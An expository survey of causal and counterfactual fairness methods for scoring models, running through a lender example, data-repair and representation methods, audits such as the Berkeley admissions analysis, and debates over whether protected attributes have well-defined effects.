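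Each college admits men and women at the same overall rate. College 1 selects by hobbies, which depend on gender. If everyone applied to its first department, it would admit 80% if all were men and 20% if all were women, so it is unfair. College 2 selects only by qualifications, which gender does not affect, so it is fair. Its admission rates for men and women still differ within departments because qualified men and women chose departments differently. Gender and qualifications both affect department choice, which makes department a collider, so comparing people within a department makes gender and qualifications dependent.

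Capuchin changes the training data so that Y ⊥ (A, I) | K. Its guarantee covers any "reasonable" classifier, meaning one that closely matches the probability of Y given its inputs in the training data. Since P(Y | A, I, K) equals P(Y | K) in the repaired data, such a classifier's predictions depend only on K and do not change with A when K is fixed.

This argument doesn't require specifying the arrows between the features, because the definition permits any effect that passes through K. It relies on the list of admissible features instead of a graph. If a lender lists years of borrowing as admissible, religion's whole effect on years of borrowing can stay in the score.

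Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the opposite problem. If College 2 kept no record of qualifications, gender and admission would be dependent within each department, and Capuchin would alter the records of a fair college.

### Independence as a database rule

The repair relies on a rule that database designers call a multivalued dependency. If two records share the same K, the table must also contain the two records made by swapping their outcomes. Suppose income is the only admissible feature. If one high earner of religion 1 repaid and another of religion 0 defaulted, the table must also contain a high earner of religion 1 who defaulted and one of religion 0 who repaid. When no record appears twice, this rule is equivalent to the independence that Capuchin requires. Real data contain duplicates, so Capuchin numbers the copies and treats the number as an extra column.

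The simplest repair, independent coupling, keeps the totals and spreads the outcomes evenly. For 100 applicants in one income band, it might do this:

| | Repaid, before | Defaulted, before | Repaid, after | Defaulted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Religion 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Both religions now have a repayment rate of 60%, the same as the whole band's original rate. Salimi and colleagues also search for repairs that add and delete as few records as possible. That goal can conflict with accuracy. Deleting 25 of the 30 defaulters from religion 0 would also equalise the rates, with 25 changes instead of 40, but it would raise the band's repayment rate to 80%. A lender that trained a model on those records would expect too few defaults.

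Independent coupling does not change P(Y | K), so a classifier that fits the repaired data perfectly makes the same predictions as one trained on K alone. Salimi and colleagues report much higher accuracy from repaired data than from dropping the other columns, which they attribute to their repairs enforcing the independence only approximately. A lender that writes its own formula can get the full guarantee more simply by leaving out A and I. Repair is more useful to an institution that must release a dataset with every column.

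A 2019 experiment applied Capuchin to the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute, marital status as inadmissible, and working hours, occupation, age and education among the admissible features. A partial repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. The measure compares the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women who share the same admissible features. Equal odds are close to the independence that the repair enforces, so the result can't show whether the list of admissible features was right.

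### Changing only the outcome column

Adding and deleting records can damage relationships unrelated to the outcome. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, give the example of an employer that prefers men for manual work regardless of strength. A repair based only on independence may produce data in which every woman is weak and every man is strong.

Their method, CausalPre, keeps the joint distribution of the features and changes only how the outcome depends on them. The user sorts the columns into A, I, K and a further group W, which contains features unrelated to the protected attribute. The new data should follow the distribution

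P(A, I, K, W) × P(Y | K, W)

CausalPre approximates it in three steps:

1. Divide the features into small, overlapping groups of strongly related columns, and estimate the distribution within each group. Estimating everything at once is impractical, since 20 columns with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations.
2. Pick the features in K and W that are most strongly related to Y, and estimate the distribution of Y given those features.
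3. Generate new records by drawing the features from the first estimate and the outcome from the second.

The method assumes faithfulness, but sorting features incorrectly is a bigger risk. The protected attribute A must not affect the features in W except through K. If a lender puts current neighbourhood in W and religion affects where people live, the generated outcomes will pass that effect on to the score. The independence tests used for feature selection could detect some of these mistakes.

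Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on a US census dataset with 196,130 records and 28 columns. It reduced measured discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network, and the models' AUC fell by less than 0.7%. All three models learned from the same repaired data, so the differences in their results show how much the guarantee depends on a "reasonable" classifier. The adapted versions of Capuchin tested here often led to more discrimination than no repair, or to a lower AUC than dropping A and I.

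### Legitimate factors that nobody recorded

Some columns are hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a lender has applicants' postcodes, which correlate with race but can also indicate that a town's only large factory is about to close. In the second, a university awards scholarships and treats family background as the protected attribute. Family background strongly affects test scores, but a high score from a poor student may also reflect resilience, which is not in the records. Treating postcodes or test scores as inadmissible discards this legitimate information too.

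Their method, LatentPre, adds an unrecorded variable L to the model. L affects the outcome and some of the inadmissible features, and is independent of A. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating L for each record and updating the model's probabilities. The outcome in the adjusted data can then depend on L, but not on the inadmissible features themselves. The researchers place L so that, for almost all parameter values, the data determine the model's probabilities up to a relabelling of L's categories.

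This guarantee holds only if the assumed model is right, including its assumption that L is independent of A. In the scholarship example, growing up poor may build resilience. Resilience would then be an effect of family background, and a prediction that used it would keep part of the effect the university wanted to remove.

### Generating counterfactual records

Data repair protects groups of people. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, aim to protect individuals by generating the record each person would have had under another value of A. Their method, CLAIRE, has three main steps:

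1. Train an encoder, a neural network that compresses X and Y into a code H, together with a decoder that reconstructs X and Y from H and A. Penalise any difference in the distribution of H between groups.
2. For each person, give the decoder H and a different value of A. Its output serves as the person's counterfactual record.
3. Train a predictor on an internal representation of the features, with a penalty whenever the representations of a person's actual and counterfactual records differ.

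Ma and colleagues concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model. One of the two assumptions they state is that A has no causes. This assumption fails in the running example of the lender, because place of origin affects religion. The codes have the same distribution in both groups, so the decoder can reproduce the 2.2-year gap in average borrowing only by adding 2.2 years when religion changes from 0 to 1, although the true effect is 1 year.

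Even if A has no causes, the generated records can be wrong. Suppose X = A + U, and take two applicants with 3 years of borrowing and the same outcome, one from each religion. If both had religion 1, the applicant already in religion 1 would still have 3 years, but the other would have 4. The encoder receives only X and Y, so it gives both applicants the same encoding, and the decoder produces the same record for both, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

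Giving A to the encoder would fix this example, but if U is symmetric around zero, the code could still be U for religion 0 and −U for religion 1. That code is independent of religion and reconstructs everyone's data perfectly, but it reverses the ranks of people with religion 1. Ruling it out takes a further assumption, such as rank preservation.

The other stated assumption is that the relationship between Y and its direct causes is the same in every group, while other relationships with Y may vary. CLAIRE therefore penalises relationships that vary between groups, to avoid using features that are effects of the outcome. For example, salary affects which car a person buys, so a salary prediction that used the car would pick up whatever effect race has on salary. But the assumption fails when the outcome itself reflects direct discrimination. If employers pay people of different races differently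 for the same education, the relationship between education and salary also varies, and CLAIRE may penalise a real cause of salary.

A 2023 study compared CLAIRE with other methods on the law school and Adult data, with race as the protected attribute. Unfairness in the table is a distance between the prediction distributions under different races, and its scale differs between datasets.

| Method | Law school: error | Law school: unfairness | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness |
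|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and A | 0.896 | 65.656 | 81.5% | 5.217 |
| All features without A | 0.909 | 10.093 | 80.9% | 1.983 |
| Unaffected inputs from a given causal model | 0.932 | 0.019 | 74.5% | 0.025 |
| CLAIRE, adversarial version | 0.910 | 0.018 | 78.0% | 0.023 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.952 | 0 | 74.5% | 0 |

CLAIRE was more accurate than the method that was given a causal model, and about as fair. However, the researchers calculated unfairness using causal models from earlier papers, so the fairness results are only as reliable as those models.

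CLAIRE was also tested in a simulation where the true causal model was known and A had no causes. Its unfairness was 2.58, compared with 3.07 for the method given the true model and 3.79 for the same method given a model with an arrow reversed. With perfect estimates, the method given the true model would have scored zero. Estimation error therefore accounts for much of these numbers, and CLAIRE's lower score is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are correct.

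### Making features orthogonal to the attribute

A simpler approach is to remove A's correlation with every feature before training. Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, first shift each column so that its average is zero. With one protected attribute, the core of their method then replaces each feature X with

X̃ = X − A × ⟨X, A⟩ / ⟨A, A⟩

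where ⟨X, A⟩ is the sum of X times A over everyone in the data. This subtracts the part of X that a linear regression on A predicts. The full algorithm can also compress the features into fewer dimensions while changing the data as little as possible. It handles several protected attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age, for which methods that compare separate groups work badly.

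Their causal model has three independent background terms, one each for A, X and Y. A depends only on its own term, so it shares no causes with the features. In the lender's example, the method would subtract the whole 2.2-year gap, which is the error that Kilbertus and colleagues warned against.

Chen and Zhu also assume that A and X are jointly normal, so features that are uncorrelated with A are independent of it. They conclude in their Theorem 2.3 that predictions from such features are counterfactually fair, but this requires a further assumption. A linear effect of A is enough, because when X = αA + U, the method leaves exactly U. Without linearity, the conclusion can fail. Let A and U be independent standard normal variables, and let X equal U when A is positive and −U when A is negative. X and A are then jointly normal and independent, but changing A from positive to negative reverses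 the sign of X for every individual. The score R = X is interventionally fair but not counterfactually fair.

Joint normality is impossible when A has only two values, as in the researchers' experiments with race and sex. Removing the correlation then equalises the groups' averages but may leave differences in spread, which a nonlinear model can use. Orthogonalisation still worked well on the COMPAS data by one measure, the average change in predicted scores, which was 0.227 for logistic regression on all variables, 0.141 when only race was left out, and about 0.006 with orthogonalisation. Orthogonalisation reduced accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.7%, but it reduced the AUC from 0.721 to about 0.675.

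The method was designed for continuous protected attributes, but it was less effective on a crime dataset that had one. It reduced unfairness from 0.235 to 0.105, while a competing adversarial training method reduced it to 0.007 with almost the same prediction error.

### Averaging over the attribute

Another approach is to include A when fitting the model and average it out afterwards. The lender fits a model f(x, a) that predicts Y from X and A, and then scores each applicant by

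R(x) = Σ_a f(x, a) P(a)

where P(a) is a fixed distribution, such as each religion's share of all applicants. The score uses the applicant's own x but not their own a. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this approach in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) developed it for insurers in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, and Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) studied it for machine learning in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. Chen and Zhu also combine it with orthogonalisation.

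A linear model with two equations shows which effects it removes:

X = αA + U

Y = γA + θX + noise

With enough data, a regression on both inputs learns f(x, a) = γa + θx. Averaging removes the direct effect γ by replacing γa with a constant, so R = θX + constant. It also prevents X from serving as a proxy for A. The averaged score has slope θ, whereas a regression on X alone would have slope θ + γ Cov(A, X)/Var(X), because X would partly stand in for the missing attribute. But X still contains αA, so changing A from 0 to 1 changes the averaged score by θα, which is A's effect through the mediator X.

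Averaging can even make the total effect larger. In the insurance example with red cars, averaging removes the race coefficient that cancelled race's effect on the price, so the effect returns. The table shows how much the score changes when A changes from 0 to 1, assuming that X = A + U, the two values of A are equally common, and U has variance 0.75.

| Outcome | Model with X and A | Model with X only | Averaged model |
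|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A + X + noise | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Y = U, as with the red cars | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the second row, averaging produces a larger effect than either of the ordinary regressions. Anyone who uses averaging therefore has to regard every effect that passes through the features as admissible. However, the method doesn't require A to have no causes, because one can see from the formula that the score does not use A directly.

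The model needs enough data on each combination of x and a. If the training data contain no member of religion 0 who has borrowed for twenty years, the average for an applicant with that record includes a prediction for a combination missing from the data.

### The assumptions compared

A lender choosing among these methods has to decide which effects it wants to remove and which assumption it can defend.

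| Method | Effect it removes | What replaces the graph | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | Effects that bypass the admissible features | A correct list of admissible features, and a classifier that matches the repaired data | Unwanted effects stay in the score, or the repair removes legitimate information |
| CausalPre | Effects that bypass the admissible features | The same, plus a list of features unrelated to A | The score picks up A's effect through a feature on the second list |
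| LatentPre | Effects that bypass the admissible features | The same lists, plus an unrecorded factor that is independent of A | The score keeps any effect of A that the factor carries |
| CLAIRE | The total effect on each individual | A has no causes, the code captures what would stay the same about a person, and the outcome's direct causes work alike in every group | Training penalises the wrong differences, so individuals' scores can still change with A |
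| Orthogonalisation | The total effect on each individual | A shares no causes with the features, and its effect on them is linear | The correction is too large or too small, or it works on average but not for individuals |
| Averaging | The direct effect and the use of features as proxies | Every effect that passes through the features is legitimate | Unwanted effects remain, and may be larger than if the lender had simply left A out |

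## Can an audit establish from data that a prediction is free of the effect?

A regulator cannot tell from a finished score whether the assumptions behind it were true, and so may want to test the score itself. Fawkes and Evans proved that a counterfactually fair score must be independent of religion given any adjustment set Z. If the score depends on religion given Z, then either the score is unfair or Z is not an adjustment set. An auditor who finds such a dependence and is sure that Z is an adjustment set can conclude that the score is unfair, without needing a causal graph or assuming faithfulness.

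Finding no dependence does not establish fairness, because there may be too few records to reveal a difference, and even exact independence does not show how much any individual's score would change if their protected attribute were different.

### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known audit of this kind is *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), in which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If admission had been unrelated to sex, 277 more women would have been admitted.

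Individual departments made the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 women in total. Six admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

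| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 560 | 63% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 30% | 2,691 | 45% |

Women mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants, male or female. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives men and women the same mix of departments. The gap then reverses, with admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups being combined. Across the whole university, Bickel and colleagues found that departments had admitted 60 more women than their overall admission rates would predict (p = 0.003).

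They also warned about two ways to misread such figures. In the department with the strongest bias against women, chance would produce a gap that large only 69 times in 100,000, but it would produce one somewhere among 85 departments about 6% of the time. A total near zero can also hide opposite biases, as when one department admits 50 women too few and another 50 too many.

### Which effect the audit is about

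The Berkeley admissions fail demographic parity, since 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted. Sex has no causes in the usual model of these data, so the gap measures the total effect of sex on admission, including the part that runs through the choice of department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness, without exempted paths, implies parity here, so the admissions fail that definition too. But the dispute was about whether departments treated men and women differently. Parity gives the wrong answer to that question because it counts differences in who applied to each department as unfairness by the departments. Someone who objects to the whole effect, including whatever steers women towards crowded fields, would accept the parity result.

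The reanalysis states the narrower question as four hypotheses. Let A be sex, X the department and R the decision:

- No arrow runs from A to R.
- Every applicant would get the same decision from a given department whatever their sex.
- If everyone applied to department x, its admission rate would be the same whichever sex everyone had.
- R is independent of A given X in the records.

The first two hypotheses are equivalent. They imply the third, which implies the fourth if no hidden variable affects both X and R. The reanalysis proves that all four allow exactly the same joint distributions of A, X and R, so data cannot distinguish between them. All four are false if the independence fails, but the first three may still be true or false if it holds. In one of the paper's examples, A (sex) is a fair coin, X (department) usually equals A, and R (the admission decision) is A XOR X XOR U, where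 U is another fair coin. Each department admits half of each sex, yet every applicant would get the opposite decision from the same department if their sex were different.

According to the reanalysis, the 1975 study found too little evidence to reject the independence. That is true of bias against women, but not of bias in general. In a chi-square test on the six departments, chance would produce differences this large only about 3 times in 1,000. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from department A, which favoured women. If no hidden variable affects both department choice and admission, the data therefore refute the claim that sex had no direct effect.

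In some departments, passing the test would have been weak evidence anyway. Department B had only 25 female applicants, so the 95% confidence interval for the women's advantage runs from about −14 to 24 percentage points.

### Hidden reasons for choosing a department

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the 1975 analysis because an unrecorded trait, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both department choice and admission. Department would then be a collider between sex and that trait. For example, the 108 women who applied to department A may have been better prepared than the 825 men, which could explain the women's higher admission rate and even hide discrimination against them.

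*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such traits but assumes that nothing unrecorded affects sex along with department or admission, and that there is no selection bias. The independence test is no longer valid, because R can depend on A given X without any direct effect. An inequality takes its place. Let R(x) be the decision a person would get from department x. If sex has no direct effect, R(x) has the same distribution for men and women. Everyone who applied to x and got in has R(x) = 1, and everyone who applied to x and was refused has R(x) = 0. So for either assignment of a and a′ to the two sexes,

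P(X = x, R = 1 | A = a) + P(X = x, R = 0 | A = a′) ≤ P(R(x) = 1) + P(R(x) = 0) = 1

These are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. A violation would show that a direct effect exists. The reanalysis also proves that when A and R each have two values, any data satisfying the inequalities fit some model without a direct effect, so no other test on these three columns could detect a direct effect that the inequalities miss.

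The researchers tested the inequalities on the six departments by updating a flat prior on the data and drawing a million possible distributions from the posterior. None violated the inequalities, and the paper concludes that fairness is "undecidable" from the data.

This test could have revealed little with these figures. The left-hand side cannot exceed the share of women who applied to a department plus the share of men who did. That total is largest for department C, at 32% plus 12%, so the left-hand side would have been at most 0.44 even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and refused all its female ones. The data would still have fit a model without a direct effect, in which each person would have chosen one department as a man and another as a woman, and only the department they would have chosen as a man would have admitted them.

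The same method changes the conclusion about a Dutch university that awarded cum laude to 6.57% of its male PhD students and 3.68% of its female ones between 2011 and 2021. The gap persists within academic fields, so the university was unfair if field and award share no hidden causes. If they may share some, whether it was unfair is again undecidable.

### Repeating an audit across many graphs

At Berkeley, the order of events settles most of the graph. An auditor with a dozen columns may have to learn the graph from the data, and the result of the audit may depend on which graph the algorithm returns. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measure that dependence as follows:

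1. State some background knowledge, such as that race precedes criminal record.
2. Resample the records with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on each new sample.
3. List every graph in each equivalence class that the algorithm returns, and fit structural equations to each graph.
4. Use each model to compute people's records under the other value of A, and run the classifier on them.
5. Report the share of predictions that change, and how much this share varies across the models.

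The first test used simulated data, where A was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the classifiers used two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Background knowledge | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A precedes X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
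| A does not affect X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
| A does not affect X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

The interval in the last row is narrow because the analysis excludes every graph with one particular arrow. The remaining graphs give similar values, and they would do so even if that arrow were real, so the narrow interval does not establish that the prediction is fair.

Valério and colleagues used the COMPAS data to audit classifiers that predict reoffending without using race as an input. With race, age and sex placed before the criminal records in the causal order, a random forest would have changed 42% of its "will not reoffend" predictions for white defendants if they had been African-American, compared with 29% for a boosted classifier and 27% for logistic regression. The interval for the boosted classifier was 28.8% to 28.8%, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of graph and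 the resampling, and every model assumed linear equations and no hidden variables.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* audits the COMPAS score itself. It uses a discovery algorithm that allows hidden common causes, then applies background knowledge to narrow the resulting class of graphs to one. Its intervals therefore account for hidden common causes but depend on that one graph being correct. Valério and colleagues instead compute intervals that account for uncertainty about the graph, assuming there are no hidden common causes.

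On the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute, an audit without background knowledge pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers placed age, native country, race and sex first in the causal order, the audit confidently found unfairness against women. Yet the graphs then varied more in the arrows among sex and its descendants, so an audit result can become more certain even as the graphs become less consistent. The researchers used only ten resamples here.

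In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three discovery procedures to the same Adult columns and found that pathways relevant to fairness could be visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. They warn that an institution can easily summarize "no identified pathway" in one graph as "no causal effect". They propose that auditors record their assumptions and omissions, and treat an indeterminate result as a legitimate finding.

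### A limit on testing independence

These audits all rely on testing or estimating conditional independence, which is hard when Z is continuous. Suppose a test of R ⊥ A | Z reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the test then also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the independence fails. An auditor would do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for any sample size, and A and R may be discrete.

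The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from religion 1 and 20% from religion 0, regardless of birthplace, and Z is the latitude of an applicant's birthplace. If we then change the thirtieth decimal of each latitude to 1 for approved applicants and 0 for the rest, the data look the same, but latitude now determines the decision, so the decision is independent of religion given Z. A test that detected dependence in the original data would also report it in the altered data, where the report would be wrong.

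A similar trick defeats attempts to certify that a prediction is free of the effect. Suppose approvals are fair coin flips unrelated to religion, and the two religions are equally common. Suppose the thirtieth decimal of each person's latitude is then set to 1 if the person is either approved or of religion 1, but not both, and to 0 otherwise. Among people with exactly the same latitude, religion now determines the decision, but no practical test would detect this.

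A lender is unlikely to use the thirtieth decimal, but the theorem shows that the auditor can rule out such cases only by assumption, not from the data. The problem disappears if Z has only a few values, since the auditor can test each one separately, or if the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z, as in an experiment.

### Certifying a score when there are many causes

An attribute such as religion may have dozens of causes, and treating them as discrete helps only when there are few of them. With 20 two-valued causes, there are over a million combinations. If all were equally common, about 95% of 50,000 applicants would share their combination with no other applicant, so there would be nobody to compare them with.

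Shah and Peters propose a test that uses information from people with similar rather than identical Z. It predicts R from Z and A from Z by regression, multiplies each person's two prediction errors together, and checks whether the average product is close to zero. The false alarm rate is approximately right in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records.

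That requirement gets stricter as Z includes more variables. Without further assumptions, at least one of the two relationships must be smooth to a degree of about half the number of variables in Z. With one variable, it needs to be little more than a curve without jumps, but with 20 it needs roughly ten derivatives. The auditor can instead assume that only a few causes matter and that their effects are linear. Either way, a certificate for a score with many causes depends on assumptions about the shape of relationships that the auditor has mostly not observed.

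The method can also give a confidence interval for the average product, which is more useful for certification than a passed test because it shows how large a dependence is still consistent with the data. But the interval bounds only the average. Suppose belonging to religion 1 raises scores by 10 points in one of the lender's two regions and lowers them by 10 in the other. If the regions are equally large and religion varies equally in both, the average product is zero. With enough records, the auditor would report a narrow interval around zero for a score that depends on every applicant's religion.

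## Should a prediction use the causes of a protected attribute, and is the attribute's effect well defined?

A score can be free of religion's effect and still favour one religion. In the running example, years of borrowing are X = A + 2Z + noise. The corrected score X − A is higher on average for members of religion 1 because it still depends on region, Z. Statistical tests cannot determine whether that is acceptable.

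### Mother's race

In the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues noted that their definition allows a score to use a cause of a protected attribute if the cause is not itself protected. They argue that if this seems counterintuitive, the problem is the list of protected attributes rather than the definition, because one would typically expect the list to include the causes of everything on it. For example, if race is on the list and mother's race is a cause of race, then mother's race should be on it too. A list that includes all the causes of its members, direct or indirect, is called ancestrally closed.

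Fawkes and colleagues read closure as an "explicit requirement" of counterfactual fairness, since without it a lender could discriminate by mother's race and still satisfy the definition. Khodadadian and colleagues assume closure and repeat the example. *Causal Fairness Analysis* also reads closure as a requirement, and criticises it as too stringent. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied that closure "was never a fundamental property" of the definition, and that the passage about it grew out of a discussion with conference reviewers and was confusingly worded. People decide which attributes deserve protection before any calculation, and that decision is a value judgement. A modeller who draws the causal graph may notice a cause that ought to be on the list of protected attributes and add it, or may decide to leave it off.

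The 2017 paper supports Silva's reading, because its definition works with any list of attributes and it takes the choice of list as given. But the worry behind the other reading remains, because such a definition does not protect against a badly chosen list.

### Which causes belong on the list

Closure gives the right answer for mother's race. A mother's race nearly determines her child's, so people who object to scoring by the child's race will object to scoring by the mother's for the same reasons.

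Closure gives the wrong answer in other cases. Motorcycling causes some disabilities, and people who ride motorcycles recklessly may also drive recklessly. If a car insurer treats disability as a protected attribute, closure would require it to ignore an applicant's riding record because riding can lead to disability. Few people would say the insurer must do this.

Place of origin falls between the two. People from a region with few banks may default more often because they earn less, and a lender that ignores this will predict less well. But nobody chooses where they grow up, and the region may have few banks because lenders once avoided the religion most people there belong to. Title VII, the US employment discrimination statute, lists national origin and religion, but not a person's home region within a country. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice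 via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that researchers should model such surroundings explicitly, instead of only asking how a prediction would change if someone's attribute were different. A lender that followed this advice would investigate why the region has few banks before deciding whether to use place of origin.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the input would be objectionable even if it had no effect on the protected attribute. Scoring by mother's race would still be objectionable, but scoring by riding record would not. Someone who objects to using place of origin only because it is correlated with religion wants demographic parity, and can ask for that directly.

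### What happens when the lender protects the cause too

Suppose the lender adds place of origin, Z, to its protected attributes. Z also affects years of borrowing, so the lender has to subtract that effect as well, rather than just leave Z out of the formula. The resulting score, X − A − 2Z, has the same average for both religions and both regions, but it contains none of the information about repayment that could be learned from an applicant's region.

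The lender also needs to know more to make this correction. To remove religion's effect, it only had to compare people from the same region, and it did not matter why the regions differed. Now the 2 years must be an effect of the region itself. Suppose 0.5 of those years arise because wealthier parents tend to live in the region with banks and their children borrow for longer. The region then adds only 1.5 years, so after subtracting 2Z, changing someone's region from 0 to 1 lowers their score by 0.5. To avoid this, the lender needs data on parents' wealth. It must then decide whether to protect wealth too and, if so, work out what causes wealth.

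The lender can stop at a cause it sees no reason to protect, and then only has to hold that cause fixed. It can also stop when the protected attributes together share no causes with the features. Ignorability then holds for the whole list, and a score is interventionally fair exactly when it is independent of all the protected attributes jointly. Closure would remove the need to adjust for anything, if the lender can record and protect every relevant cause.

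*Causal Fairness Analysis* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can do this. In the COMPAS reoffending data, race is correlated with age and sex, and in the Adult income data, sex is correlated with age and race (p < 0.001 in every case). Neither dataset records a common cause that could explain these correlations. Some correlations like these have complicated histories. For example, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and shifted the ratio of boys to girls there, so a person's sex became correlated with where they lived.

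Fawkes and colleagues suspect that the search for the causes of race has no natural end. The further back through the generations a modeller traces these causes, the harder it becomes to separate race, whose effect the modeller wants to remove, from the history that made race important.

### Is an attribute separate from its effects?

Some critics think that race is not separate from its supposed effects. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues against detecting discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. Earlier critics had mostly objected that nobody can change a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection would hold even if somebody could. It draws on constructivism, the view that social practices and meanings make racial categories what they are. If this view is right, a racial category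 partly consists of things that a causal graph would show as its effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, illustrate the argument with religion. If a causal graph has nodes for being Catholic, attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection of Christ and accepting papal infallibility, it is unclear which way the arrows should point. These practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen and oxygen are part of what water is. Causal graphs require modularity, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular graph would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the Pope's authority, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think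 these practices and beliefs remain part of what being Catholic means in society at large.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex and the Berkeley admissions. The usual graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, sex would mean something else, so we may learn little about discrimination in our world by imagining that one. They contrast sex with attached earlobes, which have no social significance. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but not discriminating in the morally distinctive sense. If society steered these people away from mathematics, they would become a group worth protecting, because of patterns that a causal graph would label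 as effects.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this criticism to counterfactual fairness. They argue that people who deny that races exist cannot make sense of the claim that Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina, and that constructivists cannot vary race separately from the social relations behind it. They call the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, scientifically outdated. They ask developers to state which theory of race they are using, and which facts about Nora they would hold fixed and why.

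In the lender example, the objection is strongest for borrowing. If avoiding loans at interest is part of belonging to religion 0, then the 1 year in the lender's equation is partly a description of what membership consists of, not just the size of an effect. The objection is weaker for place of origin, because a religion can have causes even if its effects are in dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that "because his parents were Catholic" can be a causal answer to why someone is Catholic.

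This objection is more serious for a lender that subtracts religion's effect, which must have a definite size, than for one that drops every feature X failing the test X ⊥ A | Z. A feature that is part of what the religion is will normally be correlated with religion among people from the same region, so the second lender will drop it whether or not the relationship is causal. Both lenders must avoid putting something like attendance at services into Z, because that would hold part of the religion itself fixed.

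### Changing perceptions, elements or circumstances instead

Several replies keep causal methods but change what the researcher intervenes on. In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed studying perceived race instead of race. This suits experiments in which researchers put randomly chosen names on otherwise identical résumés. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the causal inference literature now predominantly defines race's effect as the effect of perceived race.

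Kusner and colleagues also proposed using perceived race, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what it is. Mossé and colleagues add that the original problem returns, because perceiving someone's race also changes how one perceives their name, education and work history. The proposal is also of little use for a scoring formula, whose output depends only on its inputs. The corresponding effect is the change in output when someone edits the race column, which is zero if the formula omits that column.

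Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a "bundle of sticks", with components such as skin colour, name and neighbourhood, and suggest studying them one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann replies that changing one component may change how the components are related. For example, if researchers flooded a city with fictitious applications from people named Jamal, employers might revise their beliefs about how common the name is among Black people. Mossé and colleagues think that researchers can usually ignore this problem in small experiments. A lender that divided religion up in this way would have several protected attributes, such as religious schooling and attendance at services, each with its own causes and effects, and removing the effect of one would not remove the effects of the others.

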